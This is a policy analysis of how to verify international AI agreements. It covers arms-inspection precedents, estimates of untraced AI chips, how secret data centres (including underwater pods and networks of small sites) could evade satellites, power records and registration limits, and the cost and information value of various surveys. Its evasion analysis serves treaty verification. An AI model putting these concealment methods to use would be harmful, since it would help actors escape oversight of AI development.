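Arms inspectors have long had to judge whether a country's list of its weapons or materials is complete. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear material. Inspectors used the operating records of its enrichment plant to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and compared this with the list. At first the figures didn't match. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty.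 After more work on the records, the IAEA concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced, so South Africa had apparently listed its uranium correctly without disclosing that it had once been used in bombs.

South Africa had given up its programme and cooperated with the inspectors. Iraq, by contrast, denied after the 1991 Gulf War that it had ever made biological weapons. United Nations inspectors learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals needed, and Iraq couldn't account for about 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents, and after a senior official defected that August, it admitted putting them into weapons.

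Inspectors had less success with some chemical weapons. Libya declared its stocks in 2004, but after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government declared mustard agent and artillery shells that Gaddafi's government had left out. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in 2013. Inspectors then found traces of undeclared nerve agents, and Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times. Bashar al-Assad's government had declared fewer than 30 sites, but after it fell in December 2024, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said that more than 100 others might have been part of the programme.

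A gap in the records doesn't prove that anyone is hiding something. Iraq secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and kept poor records of the destruction. Several governments took the missing quantities as evidence of hidden stockpiles, but after the 2003 invasion searchers found only old, leftover munitions.

Chips allow a similar comparison between production and known stocks. Koopmanschap and Barten start with the 4.5 million frontier AI chips, out of 20.2 million worldwide, that Epoch AI had not traced to particular companies. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of these to China in general, and the other 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unexplained, a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

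That limit is too loose to exclude a dangerous site. A 5% error in the production total would be another million chips, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Some of the missing chips may also be broken, in storage, or held by small firms that nobody has surveyed. Inspectors with access to manufacturers' serial numbers could do much better, just as growth medium suppliers' records helped inspectors in Iraq.

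The AI industry has already had one minor case of paperwork not matching reality. According to FAS, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Memphis site, but photographs from a commissioned flight in 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones.

### Could a large site stay secret?

A site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. With chips as efficient as those at Stargate Abilene, the IT equipment for the same computing power would need about 80 MW. A state could keep that demand off the public grid by generating its own electricity, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a couple of hundred megawatts.

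FAS considers commercial satellite imagery well suited to following construction at known sites but not to finding unknown data centres. The images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so a single set covering all of China would cost around $140 million. Governments with their own satellites don't pay that price, but they still have to recognize the data centres in the images.

The main clue is usually the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres but a large array of cooling towers. That array would look out of place, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. An owner could make it look normal by putting the chips in a much bigger building. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units would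 resemble those on a hospital or hotel. With 100, the cluster would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

Power records have a similar weakness. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centres use about the same amount of electricity day and night, but telephone exchanges, refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines do too. The EIA has identified 137 mining sites in the United States with a total capacity of more than 10,000 MW, so an operator could disguise a hidden AI site as a mine. A foreign inspector would also need the local power company's cooperation to see the records.

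*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that a state would need 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares, to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Power and cooling look manageable. In open coastal water with a moderate current, the waste heat would change the surface temperature by less than its natural variation. Listening devices would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km to detect the pods, often inside the country's territorial waters, and even then the hum of the transformers would be hard to distinguish from that of a wind farm.

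Repairs are the biggest obstacle. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have a fault about every half hour, and even reseating a cable is difficult inside a sealed pod. The builders would also need pressure hulls, which few shipyards can supply, and one of the perhaps 20 to 30 ships that can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that inspectors would be most likely to catch such a site during construction or maintenance. They also conclude that it would be much harder to hide than a cluster in a mine or an ordinary-looking factory, where deliveries and staff attract little attention.

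Other evidence doesn't depend on what the site looks like. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could reveal a site. Technicians, builders and spies can also reveal a site that is disguised from satellites.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much computing power could escape all these checks. Its Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly and search for all existing chips. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the two countries could find 98.5% of them. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that a well-run Chinese effort starting a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% (an 80% interval) of the world's AI computing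 power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". In the post itself, the team says that its intuitions differed and that it remains very uncertain.

A count covering 98.5% of the world stock of about 50 million H100-equivalents would still leave 750,000 uncounted, enough for seven sites of 100,000 each. At the lower end of the diversion estimate, 0.1%, China could hide only 50,000.

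### Many small sites instead of one

A state could also spread its chips over many small sites and train a model across the internet. MIRI's draft treaty originally required registration only for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, so someone could keep each site below that size and, if inspectors found one, deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of this kind of training. The simulation led MIRI to add a limit of 1,280 GB of high-speed chip memory per unregistered site. MIRI says the limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites.

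MIRI thinks such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that somebody would almost certainly report it. This argument is strong for frontier-scale training but weak for smaller violations. The table is based on Scher and colleagues' assumption about chip speed and leaves out the efficiency lost by training over the internet. Each site is given a 1% chance of exposure during the year, only for illustration.

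| Size of the secret run, finished in a year | Sites of 16 H100s needed | Chance that at least one is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 2% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 20 | 18% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 200 | 87% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2,000 | nearly 100% |

The draft treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, and an offender could exceed that limit with only a few sites. Inspectors who found one site would still have to link it to the others, and MIRI accepts that an evader could make this difficult by disguising the internet traffic. A technician who has visited fifty sites would help inspectors much more than a satellite photograph of one.

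### What is hard to hide, and at what size

The table gives a rough judgement for clusters at a single site, assuming chips as efficient as those at Abilene. The judgements for sites of 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents mostly follow Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents | IT power | Largest run in a year | If the owner isn't hiding it | If the owner is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 800 MW | 3 × 10^28 FLOP | searchers will find it | very unlikely to stay secret |
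| 100,000 | 80 MW | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | searchers will find it | hard to hide, but possible for a determined state |
| 10,000 | 8 MW | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | searchers will probably find it | could well stay secret |
| 1,000 | 0.8 MW | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | searchers may well miss it | easy to hide from satellites and power records |
| 100 | 0.08 MW | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | searchers will probably miss it | someone would have to report it, or the chips would have to be traced |

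Loose chips are easier to hide than a working cluster, because they need no power or cooling. Tracking new chips from the factory avoids this problem, but for chips already sold, inspectors depend on sales records and on finding whoever has them now.

A finished model is even easier to hide, since it fits on a few storage drives. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster, so a good census of clusters would put an upper limit on how many developers could have secretly trained one at an undeclared site. The census would not reveal a secret model trained at a declared site. To find such a model, inspectors would need the developer's records or an employee willing to talk.

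These sizes also become less reassuring as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI and their co-authors estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that continues, a model that needs a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need only 10,000 in a little over two years.

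## Which counts would shift estimates most per dollar

A donor or government agency with a few million dollars a year can't pay for all of these counts. Some need only a short form, while others need laboratories or hundreds of site visits. China's computing power is a good first case because ChinaTalk's estimate has four parts, and a different survey would narrow the uncertainty in each.

### Four unknowns in one total

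ChinaTalk's range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, is about as wide as its four 90% intervals added together, which is too wide if their errors are unrelated. In that case, the distances from the medians combine as squares. For the upper end, in thousands, that gives

√(774² + 893² + 196² + 110²) ≈ 1,200,

whereas simple addition gives 1,973. The table uses both methods.

| Part | Width of its 90% interval | Share of the total width, if the parts move together | Cut in the total width from knowing this part exactly, if errors are unrelated |
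|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,200,000 | 39% | 25% |
| Smuggled | 1,151,500 | 38% | 25% |
| Made in China | 540,000 | 18% | 7% |
| Legal imports | 175,000 | 6% | under 1% |

If the errors are unrelated, the total runs from roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. Knowing the rented figure exactly would narrow that range to about 2.4 to 3.8 million, if the figure matched ChinaTalk's median. Settling the smuggled figure as well would narrow it to about 2.5 to 3.1 million. Settling both figures cuts the width of the range by 68%, but settling either one alone cuts it by only 25%, so a funder who pays for just one gets well under half the benefit of both.

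The errors may be related, though. A Chinese company that can rent all the chips it needs has less reason to smuggle any, so more rented chips probably means fewer smuggled ones. If so, the total is less uncertain than the table implies, and a count of rented chips would also help estimate the number smuggled.

The rented and smuggled parts are about equally uncertain, but the rented part is much cheaper to settle because cloud companies already have the figures in their billing records. Auditors looking for smuggled chips can only check whether exported chips are where they should be, which doesn't show where the missing ones went.

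Neither survey would give an exact figure. Suppose, as a guess, that cloud companies' answers narrowed the rented figure to between 0.9 and 1.2 million, and an audit narrowed the smuggled figure to between 320,000 and 900,000. The cloud companies' answers would then cut the width of the total's range by 23%, nearly as much as knowing the rented figure exactly, and the audit would cut it by 18%.

### What cloud companies already have to find out

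The American rule of November 2026 has made the rented part easier to count. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres and chip exporters must now check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) puts the threshold for a licence at 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800, so the threshold is only about 760 H100s.

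Morrison Foerster adds that the threshold applies across data centres that are networked to work as one. To rent 100,000 H100-equivalents without passing the threshold, Chinese companies would have to use more than 130 unconnected data centres. A list based on this rule could therefore cover nearly all large rentals, at least among companies that obey the rule.

However, licence applications alone would give an incomplete total. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and a data centre that drops its Chinese customers before the 17 February 2027 deadline need not apply. A short survey could fill both gaps by asking each company how much computing power, including for exempt uses, it was supplying to Chinese customers on 18 November 2026, the day before the rule took effect.

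The answer would go out of date quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also thinks Chinese developers may move training back to China and keep running finished models abroad. A figure for November would still show how large the gap in export controls had been, but BIS would need new figures every few months to tell whether the rule was working.

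Voluntary reporting by companies is a weaker alternative. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report from the news agency IANS, describes a bill introduced in June that would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. These tips might help investigators, but nobody could calculate a total from them because they would cover only suspicious customers.

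### What each survey would cost

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, has done so for several similar tasks. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use safeguards such as on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Bureau of Industry and Security would need ten more employees at an average of $240,000 a year, or $12 million over 2026–31. That is about $115 an hour for a working year of 2,080 hours. The rate seems realistic for a research group too, since Epoch AI spent $5 million in 2025 with 21 full-time staff, or about $238,000 each (Epoch AI, 2026).

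Technical experts cost more. CBO's *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails* (2026) estimates a cost of about $390,000 a year for each of 25 specialists, or $188 an hour.

Satellite images are a fairly small expense once analysts know where to look. FAS gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Six images a year of 200 sites, at five square kilometres each, would cost $90,000 at the lowest price and $1.8 million at $300. Most of the money goes to the people who find the sites and interpret the images. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $2.74 million grant from Coefficient Giving in March 2026 for a public data centre tracker.

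The nearest official figure for the government's cost of surveying cloud companies is in CBO's *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act* (2024), which estimated that the bill would cost the government $8 million over 2024–29. A survey may cost less, because the bill would have set up a system of controls rather than just a count. The time companies would spend is harder to estimate. The Federal Register (2025) estimates 29.7 minutes for an export licence application. If that estimate were as far off as the one for cryptocurrency miners, the true time would be about 40 hours, and the table uses this higher figure.

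An asterisk marks every figure assumed for this comparison.

| Survey | How the cost adds up | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Private return from the dozen largest cluster owners | 5,000 hours at $115, plus three officials* | $1.3 million |
| Satellite census of sites above 100 MW | the $2.74 million grant, treated as one year's cost*, plus $0.3 million for images abroad* | $3.0 million |
| Return from cloud companies on customers based in China | $1.6 million for officials, plus 100 companies* filing four times a year* at 40 hours each time* | $3.5 million |
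| Audit of exported chips | $2.4 million for officials, plus 200 site visits* at $25,000 each* | $7.4 million |
| Private return on internal models | 12 developers* filing four times a year* at 40 hours each time*, plus three officials* | $0.9 million |
| Filled table of capability tests | 60 cells, twice a year*, at the medium rate* | $20 million |
| Search of past test logs | five developers*, each using three experts for four weeks* and spending $1 a run* to have AI read 141,000 runs* | $1.2 million, once |

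BIS estimated the 5,000 hours in the Federal Register for its 2024 rule. A form asking only for owners, locations and sizes should take far less time. The audit could easily cost more than shown. CBO expects companies to have the information readily available, but it says only that their costs would stay below $214 million a year, which is too high a limit to be useful.

### Seven surveys on one scale

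These surveys measure chips, months and probabilities, so comparing them needs a common unit. One option is to describe each estimate by a factor, the top of its 90% interval divided by the bottom, and then calculate

bits gained = log₂(ln(factor before) / ln(factor after)).

Narrowing the uncertainty in an estimate from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2 gains one bit, and so does narrowing it from a factor of 9 to a factor of 3. The formula assumes the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which is roughly true of most of these estimates. Capability tests have yes-or-no answers, so their bits come from the mutual-information formula instead.

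In the last column, an answer is stale once the world has probably changed by as much as the survey's own remaining uncertainty.

| Survey | Main question | Now | Afterwards | Decision, and who makes it | Stale after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster owners | How much AI computing power is in use worldwide? | factor of 2.6 | 1.2* | what a limit on training would cover: treaty negotiators | 10 weeks |
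| Satellite census | How much is at large sites outside the United States? | 4* | 2* | where to inspect: treaty negotiators | 7 months |
| Cloud customers | How much do Chinese companies rent abroad? | 3 | 1.3* | which data centres get licences: BIS | 3 months* |
| Exported chips | How many chips have smugglers taken to China? | 7 | 2.8* | which buyers to cut off: BIS and chip sellers | 6 months* |
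| Internal models | How far ahead of released models are they? | 6* | 1.5* | whether to require outside checks before internal use: legislators | 3 months* |
| Capability tests | Does this model have a dangerous ability? | 50%* | 97% or 29%* | whether to release it, and with what safeguards: its developer | 6 months* |
| Past test logs | How often do models enter real systems during tests? | 20* | 3* | how to isolate future tests: developers and their contractors | 6 months* |

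The factor of 2.6 for large clusters comes from Epoch AI's coverage interval of 30% to 79%. If the dozen largest owners hold 80% of the world's AI computing power and analysts know the rest to within a factor of two, the total would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.2. But the world's stock recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, which is a factor of 1.2 every ten weeks. A very precise figure is therefore useful only if owners report at least every quarter or analysts can predict the growth between reports.

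Better satellite coverage would reduce uncertainty less, because images don't show which chips a site contains, and a wrong assumption about Chinese chips would affect the estimate for every Chinese site.

The figures for internal models are the weakest. No public source reports how far ahead they are, so the starting range of two months to a year is a guess.

By this measure, the return from cluster owners provides the most information, about 2.4 bits, followed by the returns on internal models (2.1) and cloud customers (1.9). The log search provides about 1.4, the satellite census 1.0 and the chip audit 0.9. The average capability test provides about a third of a bit, because a negative result leaves much doubt.

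### The order changes when a decision is waiting

Dividing the information gain by cost gives the gain per dollar. Nobody knows what most of these decisions are worth, so the easiest way to assess a survey's decision value is to work backwards from its cost. If a survey has a 20% chance of changing a decision and costs $1 million, it pays for itself when changing the decision is worth at least $5 million. This amount is listed in the table as the break-even stake. The ranges in brackets show the results if a survey's cost is half or double the estimate.

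| Survey | Bits per $1 million | Chance of changing a decision within a year* | Break-even stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal models | 2.3 (1.1–4.6) | 20% | $5 million (2–9) |
| Largest cluster owners | 1.9 (0.9–3.7) | 5% | $26 million (13–52) |
| Past test logs | 1.2 (0.6–2.5) | 50% | $2 million (1–5) |
| Cloud customers | 0.6 (0.3–1.1) | 30% | $12 million (6–23) |
| Satellite census | 0.3 (0.2–0.7) | 5% | $60 million (30–120) |
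| Exported chips | 0.1 (0.06–0.2) | 30% | $25 million (12–49) |
| Capability tests | 0.02 (0.01–0.03) | 50% | $40 million (20–80) |

The log search moves from third place to first. Developers could start it tomorrow without a new law, and they could fix whatever they found. Anthropic's search found break-ins that two victims had not noticed, so searches elsewhere seem about as likely as not to find something that needs fixing.

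The survey return from the largest cluster owners drops from second place to fifth. It would greatly improve the estimate of the world total, but no government currently limits the size of training runs, and the largest sites are mostly known already. The satellite census drops to last place for the same reasons.

The audit of exported chips rises from sixth to fourth, roughly level with the cluster return. It is expensive and would leave the smuggling estimate fairly wide, but officials could act on a single missing shipment without an accurate total. If auditors found that a buyer's chips were missing, BIS could put the company on the Entity List and Nvidia could stop supplying it.

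For cloud customers, a date is already set for BIS to decide which data centres may keep serving Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS announced the rule without quantifying the computing power involved. BIS may not be free to act on a count independently, since it says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 in January to give BIS explicit power over remote access.

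The stakes in that case look large enough. If better information let BIS avoid needless losses equal to 1% of the $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled business, it would save about $126 million, ten times the break-even stake.

Legal imports are an even clearer example of how the two rankings can differ. They contribute only 6% of the width of ChinaTalk's range, so a survey of them would rank last by its effect on beliefs, but a current licensing decision depends on them. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China. One condition in the Federal Register (2026) is that shipments of a product to China and Macau stay at or below 50% of shipments to customers in the United States. When a seller is close to that limit, a small error in the count could decide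 whether its next shipment is legal. Checking the seller's own records can settle the question at almost no cost.

Ranking the surveys by value for money also requires an estimate of how much is at stake, which the break-even column leaves out. Capability tests are sixth in that column, at $40 million, but wrongly releasing a model able to help with a biological weapon could cause far more damage than that. If a better release decision is worth $1 billion, a 50% chance of making one is worth $500 million, or 25 times the cost of the tests. On the figures above, that would put them ahead of the cloud return.

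Their last place for shifting estimates per dollar also depends on the question. Filling all 60 cells of the table costs $20 million a year and would do little to narrow an estimate of how many contain a dangerous ability. But a developer deciding on one release needs only its own cells. A single test costs about $172,000 and provides about a third of a bit, or 2 bits per million dollars, which is nearly as good as the return on internal models.

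### If the costs are wrong

Halving or doubling all the costs together leaves both rankings unchanged. If the costs are halved or doubled independently, the first three surveys in the belief ranking could come in any order, but capability tests always stay last. In the decision ranking, only the return on internal models could overtake the log search. The cloud return stays ahead of the satellite census even if the return costs twice as much as expected and the census costs half as much.

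The choice of wage matters less than that. At the specialists' rate of $188 an hour, with officials at $390,000 a year, the return from cluster owners would cost about $2.1 million instead of $1.3 million.

Secure handling could raise costs by much more than a factor of two. CBO's *H.R. 8283* (2026) estimates that running online platforms to collect and share information about threats to AI models would cost $35 million over 2026–31, with only five employees. Adding a similar platform for the return on internal models would raise that return's yearly cost from $0.9 million to about $8 million and cut its score to about 0.3 bits per million dollars. The three private returns could share one platform, so it would make more sense to set them up together than to judge each separately.

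A leak could cost more still. The earlier example, a file describing companies' defences against theft, had an expected loss of $20 million a year, which would put all three private returns behind the satellite census on belief. A list of dates and sizes would be less useful to a thief, but even a tenth of that loss would put the returns on clusters and internal models behind the log search. Asking few questions, with answers of little use to a thief, is probably the best way to keep the returns' place in the ranking.

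Funders should also ask what their own money would add. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI was trying to raise $3 million and said it could use another $10 million. It gave satellite tracking in China and other countries as one use for larger donations. In October it received $22.7 million in general support, more than four times what it spent in 2025, so it may now be able to pay for that expansion without further donations. If so, another donation for the same purpose would buy less than the table suggests. No donor can buy the private returns, because only a government can make companies answer.

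The ranking depends more on the guessed chance that a count will change a decision than on the count's price. The return from cluster owners and the satellite census each have a 5% chance, mainly because no treaty on training is close. If governments began serious talks on a limit and the chance rose to 50%, the break-even stakes would fall to $2.6 million for the return and $6 million for the census. The two counts would then rank second and fourth instead of fifth and last.
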